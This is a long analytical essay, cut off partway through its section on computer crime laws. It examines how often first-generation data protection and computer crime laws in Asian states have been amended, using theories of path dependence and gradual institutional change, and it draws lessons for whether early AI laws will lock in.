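# How Often Early Technology Laws in Asia Were Amended, and What That Means for AI Governance

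## What would it mean for an early technology law to lock in?

Since the 1990s, most states in Asia have passed their first laws on digital technology. Data protection acts govern how organisations may collect and use information about people, e-commerce acts give electronic contracts and signatures legal force, and other acts cover cybersecurity and computer crime. Several states have now also passed their first laws on artificial intelligence (AI). A first-generation law is a state's first national statute on a subject. Many people who work on AI policy think first-generation laws matter more than later ones, because they expect the first rules to last.

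If first laws rarely change, whoever influences the drafting influences the rules for decades, and a ministry, company or campaign group should get its people involved now. If legislatures reopen these laws every few years, those who missed the first round can come back with better evidence, and an early mistake does less harm. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues that agreement on regulation is hard to win and governing institutions prefer stability, so rules "are more likely to persist than to be revisited", even when new evidence counts against them. Part of this claim about how legislatures behave can be tested against the amendment records of older technology laws.

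### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which an early choice has become so hard to reverse that it persists even when people would now choose differently. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes much the same distinction for AI, but many writers do not. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* lists meanings of the term that range from the past influencing the future to a lock-in that makes change unlikely or impossible. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses one of the stricter meanings. He follows Margaret Levi in saying that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high".

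A law is locked in only if it stays in place even though people want something else. A law that goes unamended for twenty years because everybody finds it adequate is not locked in. A long period without amendments is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, while a series of large amendments is fairly strong evidence against it, at least for the parts that changed.

Pierson explains the underlying process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of drawing red rises to two in three. After three reds in a row, it is four in five. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more can shift the mix by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who filled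 the urn a hundred times would probably get a hundred different final mixes, each settled largely by a few early draws that were partly luck. Each step down a path makes the next step down the same path more likely, which economists call increasing returns.

The urn is a poor model for statutes in one respect, because nobody in the story can empty the urn and start again, while a legislature can normally repeal an act by the same kind of vote that passed it. If legislation locks in, something must stop legislators from repealing it, or from wanting to.

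Compliance costs are usually the first explanation offered for lock-in. Companies that fall under a new data law appoint officers, rewrite contracts and build software, and they do not want to do it all again. Pierson points out that the common name for this, "sunk costs", is a poor one, because economists use it for money that is gone and should not affect the next decision. Companies have a reason to keep the old rule because their earlier investment is still useful under it, while a new rule would require another investment. Compliance costs therefore protect some parts of a law from amendment much better than others. Companies build systems around a consent rule, for example, but a legislature can double the maximum fine without requiring any change to those systems.

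Rules also create groups with an interest in keeping them. The best example is in Hacker's (2004) study of American social policy, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. In 1974 the US Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, chiefly pensions. One clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and then fairly easily stopped Congress from revising the clause. People fear something similar with AI law, where a short early provision passed with little debate could have a large effect and create a group with strong reasons to defend it. But the US political system has unusually many points at which a bill can be blocked.

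Agencies have an interest in defending their powers. Hacker finds that policies are more durable when they create large organisations with substantial set-up costs, serve organised groups, and involve long-term commitments that people plan their lives around. Pierson adds that people in authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. A regulator will resist abolition, but it will also ask for heavier fines and a wider remit. Agency self-interest is therefore a reason to expect laws to grow rather than stay unchanged.

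Finally, parliamentary time is scarce, and politicians focus on the near future. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on the long-term finances of the US pension system because they were "some other guy's problem" in 2010, as Pierson quotes him. Legislators can likewise put off amending an outdated technology law that has caused no scandal, and how long they do so depends on the legislature. Hacker, drawing on the political scientist George Tsebelis, notes that change gets harder as more bodies must agree to it, as their views lie further apart, and as each body becomes more united internally. These obstacles should be weak where one party controls the chamber and passes what the government sends it, although ministries can still obstruct each other before a bill reaches the chamber.

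According to *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, a legal approach is harder to change when more of the law relies on it. For example, a definition of personal data that the banking, health and telecommunications statutes all borrow is harder to alter than one that appears in a single act. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway argues that judge-made law is inherently path dependent, because courts must follow or at least weigh earlier rulings, and each ruling makes similar ones more likely. Legislatures don't have to defer to their predecessors in this way, so the argument applies to statutes mainly through how courts interpret them.

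Specialists disagree about how common real lock-in is. Pierson thinks self-reinforcing processes are widespread in politics and often harder to reverse there than in markets. He calls most policies remarkably durable, though easier to change than constitutional rules. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen read the later literature as suggesting that strict lock-in is rare and that institutions usually change in small steps.

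### The Collingridge dilemma

A second argument, often made alongside the first, concerns the technology rather than the statute. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that it is difficult and expensive to control.

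Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI worsens the problem because it develops fast, works opaquely and spreads across sectors. Shen also argues that states make it worse by legislating with their rivals in mind and stretching national security to cover supply chains and data, which distorts what each could learn from the others' experience of regulating.

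The case for acting early usually rests on the second half of the dilemma. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI, explains its choice of early hearings by quoting the political theorist Langdon Winner. He argues that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, because choices then harden in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". Statutes are not on Winner's list, and they can be easier to change than the equipment they govern. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, as Jedlička recounts, settled a commercial war over the width of railway track. Parliament could have repealed the act quickly, but repeal would not have moved the track already laid.

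The dilemma gives us reason to expect first laws to be poor, because legislators know little about the technology when they write them, and so to want those laws to be easy to revise. It also gives us reason to doubt that revision will accomplish much, even where the votes are there, because the technology is entrenched by then. Amendment records can show whether legislatures return to their first laws, but not whether they do so in time to affect the technology. Even if Asian legislatures turn out to amend often, their amendments may still have come too late.

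### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that first laws lock in may mean that the text stays the same, that the law is never repealed, or that its basic design stays the same. A list of amendments is enough to test the first claim, and checking for a repeal date is enough to test the second. The third takes more work, because it requires comparing the old and new versions to see whether the same kind of regulator still enforces the same kinds of duty on the same kinds of organisation.

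An institution can survive while its rules change. Mahoney and Thelen open with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers around 2000. The House of Lords still exists, but its rules are very different from those of 1900. A parliament can also repeal an act and pass its main provisions again under a new title, so that the law is gone but its design survives.

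For people deciding where to put effort, whether a law's design locks in matters more than whether its text does. A campaigner who got a consent rule into a first data protection act will care far more about whether the rule survives than whether the act keeps its name. Amendment counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they mostly measure changes to the text.

### Four ways a law can change

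Amendment counts also miss changes in a law's effects that occur while its text stays the same. Political scientists sort gradual change into four forms: displacement, layering, drift and conversion. Mahoney and Thelen take this scheme from Streeck and Thelen's *Introduction* to the 2005 volume *Beyond Continuity*. A hypothetical statute shows how the four forms differ.

Suppose a state passes a Customer Records Act in 2005. Any company that keeps records about customers on its own computers must register with a Registrar in the communications ministry. The company must also get a customer's consent before passing those records to another company. The maximum fine for breaking either rule is $10,000.

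Displacement means replacing old rules with new ones. For example, in 2015 parliament repeals the Customer Records Act and passes a Personal Data Act, which replaces the Registrar with an independent commission. Displacement can also be gradual. Parliament might keep the old act but open a voluntary certification scheme, which companies come to prefer until hardly any still register under the act.

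With layering, the old rules stay and new ones go on top. Parliament keeps registration and consent, adds a duty to report data breaches in 2012, and adds a right to have records deleted in 2018. Each addition is modest, but together they may turn a law about filing forms into a law about individual rights, which is why Mahoney and Thelen warn that small layers can add up to a large change.

Drift happens without a vote, when circumstances change and the text of the law stays the same. By 2020 most companies rent space in other firms' data centres, so the phrase "on its own computers" no longer describes them and the act covers almost nobody. The fine has also lost value. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, 10,000 dollars after twenty years buys what about 3,800 dollars bought at the start. Drift can look accidental when it is deliberate. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of Japan's Liberal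 Democratic Party, which kept its dominance in part by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there. Hacker likewise attributes much drift to people who block updates on purpose.

In conversion, officials or courts put old rules to new uses. Suppose the Registrar begins to refuse registration to any company that stores records abroad. The filing requirement then restricts where companies may keep data, even though the act's wording hasn't changed. In Mahoney and Thelen's American example, conversion increased protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created an equal employment commission that was weak more or less by design. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. Together they produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

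Which form to expect depends on how easily opponents can block change and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. The main authorities disagree about every combination of these two factors, even though Mahoney and Thelen say they adapted their scheme from Hacker's.

| Setting | Mahoney and Thelen expect | Hacker expects |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can block change; officials have little discretion | Layering | Drift |
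| Opponents can block change; officials have wide discretion | Drift | Conversion |
| Opponents are weak; officials have little discretion | Displacement | Layering |
| Opponents are weak; officials have wide discretion | Conversion | Formal revision |

The two accounts differ partly because they define the power to block differently. Mahoney and Thelen assume that people who can stop a bill can often stop a reinterpretation too. Hacker argues that reinterpretation depends on the policy itself, specifically how much discretion it allows and how strong the coalition behind it is. The bottom row probably matters most for Asia, where many technology statutes leave the detail to ministries and many governments seldom lose a vote. If Mahoney and Thelen are right, such laws should change mainly through reinterpretation, whereas if Hacker is right, legislatures should be amending or replacing them.

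A law that was never amended may still have changed enormously in practice, because a list of amendments doesn't record drift or conversion. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) calls them "hidden faces of institutional change". Hacker had already warned that reading statutes is a poor way to judge what a policy does where officials or companies have wide discretion.

### The counting rules

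Asia here means East, Southeast, South and Central Asia. This includes China, Japan, Mongolia and the two Koreas; the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations; the eight members of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation; and the five former Soviet republics of Central Asia. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan are counted separately because each has its own legislature and statute book, which implies no judgement on their status. The Gulf states, Iran, Turkey, Israel and the Caucasus are excluded, as are the laws of provinces and of states within federations.

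A first-generation statute must be mainly about the subject and apply generally. This excludes a privacy clause in a banking act, as well as an act that covers only the files of government offices. Because of the second exclusion, where a state later merged a government-only act into a general one, the measured period starts only with the general act and leaves out what was arguably a revision.

The time to first substantial revision runs from a law's enactment to the passage of its first substantial amendment or replacement. Enactment is the day the legislature passed the law, or the day of signature or promulgation if that is the only date on record. Entry into force would be a worse starting point because it can come years later, and a legislature sometimes amends an act before it takes effect, which would produce a negative time. Counting stops in early December 2026. Laws that have not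 been substantially revised by then are censored cases, meaning that only a minimum time is known. For example, the time for an unrevised act from mid-2023 is at least three years. Leaving these cases out would make Asian legislatures look quicker to revise laws than they are, because only laws that had already been revised would be counted.

Each amending act gets one of four codes. A consequential amendment only keeps the law consistent with another law, for example after a ministry is renamed. A minor amendment changes the law's content, such as the deadline for the Registrar's annual report, but does not change its duties, rights, scope, regulator or penalties. A substantial amendment changes at least one of those five things. A replacement is a repeal together with a new law on the same subject. If an act does several of these, it gets the code for the most significant one.

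Streeck and Thelen criticise scholars for understating change or treating all of it as minor adjustment. Lists of amendments can cause the opposite error by making change look greater than it was. South Korea's data protection act has been amended many times, but some of those amendments only updated the name of a ministry. The five-part test guards against both errors, but its threshold for a substantial amendment is low. A slightly higher fine and a new regulator both qualify, so the number of substantial amendments will overstate how often a legislature rethought its law.

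Subordinate rules go in a separate column. These are the decrees, regulations and guidelines that the executive issues under a law without a new vote in parliament. They can change what companies must do more than many amendments do, so leaving them out would hide those changes. But a new decree does not mean that parliament reopened the law, and ministries issue so many subordinate rules that they would dominate a combined count.

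Provisions that never came into force are also a separate case. A legislature can pass a section and leave the start date to a minister, who then never sets one. The section appears in the statute book but binds nobody. If it was in the original act, its survival is not evidence for or against lock-in, because no company ever had to comply with it. If it was added by amendment, the addition changed the text of the act but not the rules people had to follow.

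## How often have data protection laws in Asia been amended?

The official text of South Korea's 2011 Personal Information Protection Act ends with a dated list of the acts that amended it. Before 2011, one statute covered government agencies' files and another covered online companies. The 2011 act was the first to bind nearly everyone who handles personal data for work, so it counts as Korea's first-generation law.

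### South Korea

South Korea formally published its Personal Information Protection Act on 29 March 2011. The official text from the Personal Information Protection Commission (2025), the country's data protection regulator, lists eleven amending acts up to April 2025. The National Assembly passed two more in 2026, bringing the total to thirteen.

| Promulgated | Main change | Code |
|---|---|---|
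| 23 March 2013 | Follows a reorganisation of ministries | Consequential |
| 6 August 2013 | Restricts the use of national identity numbers and adds fines for leaking them | Substantial |
| 24 March 2014 | Requires organisations to encrypt identity numbers | Substantial |
| 19 November 2014 | Follows a reorganisation of ministries | Consequential |
| 24 July 2015 | Makes it easier for victims of leaks to win compensation | Substantial |
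| 29 March 2016 | Makes large organisations tell people where they obtained their data | Substantial |
| 18 April 2017 | Requires written consent forms to highlight the important terms | Substantial |
| 26 July 2017 | Follows a reorganisation of ministries | Consequential |
| 4 February 2020 | Strengthens the regulator and creates rules for pseudonymised data | Substantial |
| 14 March 2023 | Adds new individual rights, rules on transfers abroad and larger fines | Substantial |
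| 1 April 2025 | Makes some foreign companies name their Korean subsidiary as representative | Substantial |
| 10 March 2026 | Raises the maximum fine to 10 per cent of revenue | Substantial |
| By September 2026 (passed 20 August) | Allows some reuse of personal data for AI development | Substantial |

Three of the thirteen acts can easily be excluded. An earlier edition of the text (Ministry of the Interior and Safety, 2017) labels the acts of March 2013, November 2014 and July 2017 with the name of the Government Organization Act, which creates and names Korea's ministries.

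Without those three, the count falls from thirteen to ten, or about one substantial amendment every eighteen months. The first of the ten came 2.4 years after enactment. Greenleaf, in *Korea’s PIPA*, describes the act as "amended regularly since 2012", but the official list starts in March 2013, and the first entry that changed anyone's duties dates from August 2013.

Even a count of ten is generous, because several of these acts were narrow. The August 2013 act dealt with resident registration numbers, the national identity numbers that Korean companies had long collected from customers. According to Inside Privacy's *Korea strengthens protection for resident registration numbers*, it barred organisations from collecting the numbers based on consent alone and set a fine of up to 30 million won (about 27,000 US dollars at the time). The 2014 act added a duty to encrypt the numbers, as Dissent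 (2014) reported in *Standing committee passes ‘Privacy Act’ to beef up regulations on personal data* while the bill was still in committee. The 2025 act applies only to overseas businesses that have a Korean subsidiary, as Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Personal Information Protection Act* explains. Each of these acts added a duty without revising the law as a whole.

Only four of the ten acts, those of 2015, 2020, 2023 and March 2026, changed the rules for most organisations. Korean officials seem to have used an even stricter standard. Asia Business Daily's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* calls the 2023 act the first substantive full revision since 2011, although six earlier acts pass the five-part test.

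The number of inserted articles is another rough measure of how much the Korean law changed. Korean drafters keep the original article numbers and give each inserted article a suffix, such as 28-8. In July 2017, after eight amending acts, the law had six such articles. In April 2025, after three more acts, it had 49. Thirteen of those only set out how the commission is organised, but even without them, the law by this measure changed much more after July 2017, when amendments were less frequent.

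The number of acts also depends on whether parliament combines bills. The July 2015 act combined provisions from nine bills, according to National Law Review's *Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act Passed in the National Assembly* (2015). If the Assembly had passed each bill separately, the Korean total would be eight higher, but the law would be the same. The count also misses some changes to data protection because they were made in other statutes. In March 2026 Korea also amended its Network Act, which covers online services, and Yulchon's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act, Its Enforcement Decree* (2026) notes that this created a separate system of fines for data breaches.

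### What the larger Korean amendments did

The 2015 act allowed victims of a leak to claim up to 3 million won in compensation without proving how much they had lost. It also allowed courts to award up to three times the actual damage if an organisation had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

In 2020 the Assembly changed the role of the commission, which had been mainly an advisory and deliberative body while ministries did most of the enforcement. The consolidated text of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020) makes it a central administrative agency with nine commissioners. The president's party recommends two of them and the other parties recommend three. The commission sits under the prime minister, but the prime minister's general power to direct agencies does not cover its investigations or its handling of complaints.

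The same act defined pseudonymised data as information whose identifying details have been removed or replaced, so that it identifies a particular person only when combined with other information kept separately. Organisations, including companies, may use such data without consent for statistics, scientific research (including privately funded research) and public archives. The act also moved the data rules for online companies from the Network Act to a separate chapter.

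The 2023 act deleted that chapter and put online and offline organisations under the same rules. It gave people the right to have their data sent to another organisation. The *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) also lists a right to refuse a decision made entirely by automated processing, or to ask for an explanation of it. Other new articles cover cameras that people wear or mount on moving objects, and transfers of data abroad, which the commission can order an organisation to suspend. The maximum fine became 3 per cent of an organisation's total sales.

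Three years later, the Assembly changed the rules on fines again. The March 2026 act raises the ceiling from 3 to 10 per cent of total revenue in certain cases, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea*. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum rises from 30 billion won to 100 billion. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), describes two of these cases: repeated violations within three years, and a violation that harms at least 10 million people. Both require intent or gross negligence, so most violations will still fall under the lower ceiling.

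According to the law firm BKL, the March act also requires a company to tell the commission when it removes its chief privacy officer, and requires the officer to report important matters to the board. Organisations above a certain size will need a security and privacy certificate that used to be voluntary. Most of the act took effect on 11 September 2026, and the certificate requirement takes effect in July 2027.

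By then the Assembly had amended the law again. On 20 August it passed an act that lets organisations reuse lawfully collected data to develop AI if the commission approves (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026). The act takes effect on 9 March 2027. On 23 November the commission published a draft decree with the detailed safeguards (박, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*, 2026). A wider reform may follow, since the commission spent most of August consulting the public on changes to the whole privacy framework (PIPC, 2026).

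### Fourteen laws compared

The table below applies the same test to thirteen other laws. The two dates in each row come from the same stage of lawmaking, such as passage or promulgation. The count runs to early December 2026 for Korea, Japan and Kazakhstan. For the others it stops at the end of 2025, so it excludes anything passed in 2026, and the minimum times for unrevised laws are up to a year shorter than they would be with the later cutoff.

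| Jurisdiction | Enacted | First substantial revision | Years between | Substantial revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | March 2011 | August 2013 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Kazakhstan | May 2013 | November 2015 | 2.5 | At least 4 |
| Sri Lanka | March 2022 | October 2025 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Singapore | October 2012 | November 2020 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Japan | May 2003 | September 2015 | 12.3 | 4 |
| Malaysia | June 2010 | October 2024 | 14.4 | 1 |
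| Taiwan | August 1995 | May 2010 (replacement) | 14.8 | 4 |
| Hong Kong | August 1995 | July 2012 | 16.9 | 2 |
| Philippines | August 2012 | None | At least 13.4 | 0 |
| Thailand | May 2019 | None | At least 6.6 | 0 |
| China | August 2021 | None | At least 4.4 | 0 |
| Indonesia | September 2022 | None | At least 3.3 | 0 |
| India | August 2023 | None | At least 2.4 | 0 |
| Vietnam | June 2025 | None | At least 0.5 | 0 |

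The last column overstates how unusual Korea is. Korea's count of ten includes every small act that added a duty, while the other rows list the main revisions and may miss minor ones. It is fairer to compare Korea's four broad amendments with the four in Japan or Taiwan.

Age accounts for much of the difference between revised and unrevised laws. Legislatures have revised seven of the eight laws that date from before 2015, all except the Philippine one, but only one of the six later laws. This suggests that first laws are usually revised eventually, though four of the older laws went more than twelve years without substantial changes. In Hong Kong, people who lost the argument over direct marketing in 1995 had to wait 17 years, until 2012, for the legislature to take it up again.

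### The older laws

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Protection of Personal Information in 2003. The original act was light, exempting businesses that held data on 5,000 people or fewer and leaving each ministry to supervise its own industries. In 2009 responsibility for the act moved from the Cabinet Office to a new Consumer Affairs Agency, but the ministries kept their supervisory powers. This therefore counts as a consequential amendment, meaning one that only adjusts the act to fit another law.

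The first substantial revision, in 2015, created a single regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and ended the exemption for small businesses. It also added stricter rules for sensitive data, such as medical histories, and for sending data abroad. In 2020 the Diet made it compulsory to report serious breaches and raised the maximum criminal fine to 100 million yen for a company that defies the commission's orders. A year later it merged the separate statutes for national government bodies into the main act, which then came to cover local governments as well.

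Japan passed the fourth substantial revision of its data protection law on 10 July 2026. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* identifies the provisions on administrative fines, children's data and biometric data as especially important for companies. Before this revision, the commission could not impose financial penalties itself, and a company risked prosecution only if it kept breaking the law after being ordered to stop.

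Under the new rules, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission can order a surcharge when a company has made money from certain violations, failed to take reasonable care, and significantly harmed the interests of more than 1,000 people (A&O Shearman, *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*, 2026).

The surcharge corresponds to what the company received for the violation, whereas Korea uses a percentage of revenue. A Japanese company that unlawfully sells customer lists could lose the proceeds, but one that leaks them through poor security would probably pay no surcharge, because security failures are not among the listed violations. The act also requires companies to go through a parent or other legal representative when they need consent from someone under 16, and to notify people before collecting certain biometric data, such as facial features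 that a camera can capture unnoticed. It relaxes some other consent rules, including for statistics and AI training.

Most of the 2026 act will take effect by 17 July 2028, on a date the cabinet has yet to set. Earlier Japanese amendments were also slow to take effect, with the main parts of the 2015 act starting after twenty months and those of the 2020 act after twenty-two. The dates in the table therefore show when a legislature passed an amendment, which can be two years before anyone has to comply with it.

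Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance dates from 1995. The 2012 amendment required companies to inform people and get their consent before using their data for direct marketing or passing it to others for that purpose. In 2021 the legislature criminalized doxxing, which is publishing someone's personal details without consent, either to harm them or with disregard for whether it does. It also gave the privacy commissioner power to investigate and prosecute such cases and to order the material removed. Both amendments added rules on a particular problem and left most of the ordinance unchanged. One original section, which restricts transfers of data abroad, had still not come into force three decades after the legislature passed it.

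Taiwan's first law, also from 1995, covered only data processed by computer, and in the private sector it applied mainly to specified industries such as banks, hospitals and telecommunications companies. In 2010 the legislature rewrote every article, changed the title and extended the law to all organisations and to paper records. This was formally an amendment of the full text, but it counts as a replacement here because none of the old wording had to be kept. The 1995 law only just meets the requirement that a first-generation law apply generally. If the 2010 law is treated as the first instead, the time to first substantial revision falls from 14.8 years to 5.6.

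Taiwan next revised its data protection law in December 2015. The government had brought most of the 2010 law into force in 2012 but held back two articles, one of them on sensitive data, because organisations said they could not comply. The legislature rewrote both before they took effect. The 2015 act also dropped the requirement that consent be in writing. A 2023 amendment raised the maximum fine for poor security to 15 million Taiwan dollars and provided for an independent commission to take over from the ministries. Further amendments, promulgated in November 2025, set out the commission's powers and require organisations to report breaches to it.

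Singapore and Malaysia have each made one large revision. Singapore's 2020 amendment to its 2012 act introduced compulsory breach reporting and new exceptions to consent. It also raised the maximum fine for larger organisations from 1 million Singapore dollars to 10 per cent of their turnover in the country. The amendment included a right to have data moved to another organisation, but the government did not bring that right into force with the rest. Earlier, in 2016, a statute that created a new media and communications authority also made it the legal body behind the data protection commission. The commission kept its name and powers, so the change counts as a consequential amendment, not a substantial revision. If the change counted as creating a new regulator, Singapore's time to first substantial revision would be under four years instead of eight.

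Malaysia's data protection act received royal assent in 2010 but did not take effect until November 2013, so the 2024 revision came only eleven years after companies first had to comply. The revision requires organisations to report breaches and appoint data protection officers, and it gives people a right to move their data between organisations. The security rule now also covers firms that process data on behalf of others. The revision also raised the maximum fine for breaking the act's main principles from 300,000 to 1 million ringgit.

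Kazakhstan's record looks much more like Korea's. Its parliament passed a personal data law in 2013 and by late 2015 had added a requirement to store personal data inside the country. Amendments in 2020 gave one government body responsibility for data protection, and amendments in 2023 introduced breach notification. According to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026), the president signed another amending law on 24 June 2026, and most of its data protection provisions were due to take effect on 25 August.

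The title of that law also covers digitalisation, road traffic and advanced transport technology. When a legislature amends many statutes at once, changing the data protection law takes little extra parliamentary time, which weakens one of the usual explanations for lock-in. Amending laws in bulk also makes individual amendments easy to miss, so Kazakhstan's figure of four is a minimum. The government separately issued a new version of its rules on security measures, which took effect on 12 July. These are subordinate rules, so they do not add to the count.

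### Laws that legislatures have left alone

The Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012 is the strongest example of a first law that has not been amended. Kazakhstan's law is newer and has been amended at least four times. But the rules for Philippine companies have changed even though the law's text has not. The law provides for prison terms and criminal fines, and in 2022 the National Privacy Commission issued a circular that added administrative fines of up to 3 per cent of annual gross income, capped at 5 million pesos for a single act. In Korea, the National Assembly changed such fines by amending the law, so those changes appear in the amendment count.

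China has also changed the effect of its law through subordinate rules. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires organisations to complete one of several official procedures before sending personal data abroad. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, exempted many transfers, including those by most companies that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. The law allows the regulator to set other conditions for transfers, so the regulator could make this change without an amendment.

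Thailand's executive used a similar power to delay the Personal Data Protection Act of 2019. The act was due to apply in full after one year, but two royal decrees exempted most organisations until June 2022. By the end of 2025, it had therefore applied in full for only three and a half years, about half the time shown in the table.

Indonesia's 2022 law gave organisations two years to comply and left the president to set up a data protection agency, which did not exist when that period ended in October 2024. The Constitutional Court has already changed the law's duty to appoint a data protection officer. The law listed three conditions for this duty and joined them with "and", which suggested that the duty applied only to organisations that met all three. In 2025 the court ruled that the word must mean "and/or", so any one of them is enough.

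India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government did not issue the rules needed to implement it until November 2025, and the main duties begin eighteen months after that. Few companies have yet had reason to build systems around the Act or to ask for changes based on experience.

### Sri Lanka and Vietnam

Sri Lanka amended its data protection law before the main duties took effect. Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in March 2022, with those duties due to start three years later. As the date approached, the government postponed it, and in October 2025 parliament amended the act. The amendment loosened some of the duties and removed the fixed deadline, letting the minister choose when each part would start. The time between passage and amendment was one of the shortest in the table. Companies had not yet complied with the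 main duties, so they had little reason to defend the original rules.

Vietnam's government issued the country's first general data protection rules, Decree 13, in April 2023. The National Assembly passed a full Personal Data Protection Law in June 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The table counts only statutes as first-generation laws, so it measures from the 2025 law. For companies in Vietnam, however, the 2025 law replaced existing rules. It passed 2.2 years after the decree was issued, slightly less time than Korea took to make its first substantial amendment.

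## How often have cybersecurity and computer crime laws been amended?

Computer crime laws are among the oldest technology laws in Asia. Singapore passed one in 1993, two years before Hong Kong and Taiwan passed their first data protection laws. Computer crime laws make it a crime to break into computers, damage data or intercept messages, and in many Asian states they also ban some kinds of online publishing.

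Cybersecurity acts came later and mostly put duties on organisations. Typically, an agency designates systems essential to the country, such as power grids, payment networks and hospitals. Their operators must audit them and report attacks.

Legislatures have generally been slower to amend computer crime acts than cybersecurity acts. If compliance costs, the usual explanation for lock-in, were the main obstacle to change, the opposite should be true. Those costs arise mainly under cybersecurity acts, because obeying a ban on hacking does not require buying software.

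Indonesia and India put their computer offences in their e-commerce statutes, so those two laws are counted with the e-commerce laws.

### Computer crime acts

Singapore's Computer Misuse Act of May 1993 began with a handful of offences, such as unauthorised access and unauthorised changes to data. Parliament first amended it substantially 5.1 years later, in June 1998. The amendment criminalised disclosing access codes and obstructing the use of a computer, and set heavier penalties for attacks on protected computers, such as those used in banking and public safety.

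In 2003 parliament let the minister order measures against threats to national security or essential services. In 2013 it widened that power and added "Cybersecurity" to the act's title. It amended the act again in 2017 to cover people who trade in hacked personal data or hacking tools, and in 2023 to cover people who hand over their national digital identity login details for criminals to use.

Parliament left the original offences in place throughout and kept adding to them, a clear example of layering. In 2018, it passed a separate Cybersecurity Act, moved the minister's security power into it, and restored the older act's previous title. These changes to the older act count as a consequential amendment, so they are not among its five substantial amendments.

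Malaysia copied much of the same model in its Computer Crimes Act of 1997 and left it unchanged until Parliament passed a replacement in July 2026, 29 years later. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026), the old act covered a narrow set of offences, did not cover identity theft, and defined "computer" in a way that no longer matched the technology. Online crime had meanwhile grown sharply. Prosecutors filed 8,014 online fraud charges in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Universiti Malaya (2026).

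Malaysia's parliament changed the rules on online conduct for years without amending the 1997 computer crime act. It amended the penal code and the communications law, and passed a Cyber Security Act in 2024 and an Online Safety Act in 2025. The lack of amendments to the 1997 act therefore looks like drift only if one considers that act by itself.

The replacement bill passed both houses within four weeks of its introduction. The deputy prime minister introduced it on 22 June 2026, the lower house passed it on 1 July, and the upper house passed it on 20 July. The government expects to bring it into force in early 2027, according to The Star's *Cybercrime Act to be enforced in early 2027, says Home Ministry* (2026). Until then, the 1997 act still applies.

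The new act keeps and broadens the old offences and adds many others, including computer fraud, identity theft, and distributing manipulated audio or video to commit a crime. The maximum prison term for simple unauthorised access falls from five years to three, but the maximum fine doubles to 100,000 ringgit.

The larger change is that officials will be able to order online service providers to block content, record traffic data in real time and intercept messages. Refusing can bring a fine of up to 1 million ringgit and, for individuals, up to ten years in prison. *Dewan Rakyat passes Cybercrimes Bill* (Morden, Buang and Mazrul, 2026) reports that members of parliament raised concerns about surveillance and civil liberties, and that the deputy prime minister replied that the powers would be subject to checks and balances. The free-speech group ARTICLE 19 (2026) said the bill lacked human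 rights safeguards.

Japan's law is much narrower than either of these and does not deal with online speech. The Act on Prohibition of Unauthorised Computer Access, promulgated in August 1999, mainly punishes people who get into a networked computer by using someone else's password or exploiting a security flaw. The main revision came 12.6 years later, in March 2012, when the Diet made it an offence to collect other people's passwords or run a phishing site and raised the maximum prison term for unauthorised access from one year to three. A year earlier, the Diet had made creating a computer virus a crime, but it did so in the penal code, so that change does not appear in a count of amendments to the 1999 act.

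Thailand's Computer Crime Act of June 2007 covers both hacking and content. One clause, aimed at forgery and fraud, punished people for putting false data into a computer system. People who felt insulted online also used it to bring defamation cases, which is an example of conversion, where an existing rule is used for a new purpose.

The first amendment, published in January 2017 after 9.6 years, partly reversed this by excluding defamation from the clause. It also let service providers avoid liability by removing content after a complaint. But overall, the amendment gave officials more control over content. It set penalties for false data likely to harm public safety or economic security, and it created a committee that can seek a court order to block material contrary to "good morals" even if the material breaks no law.

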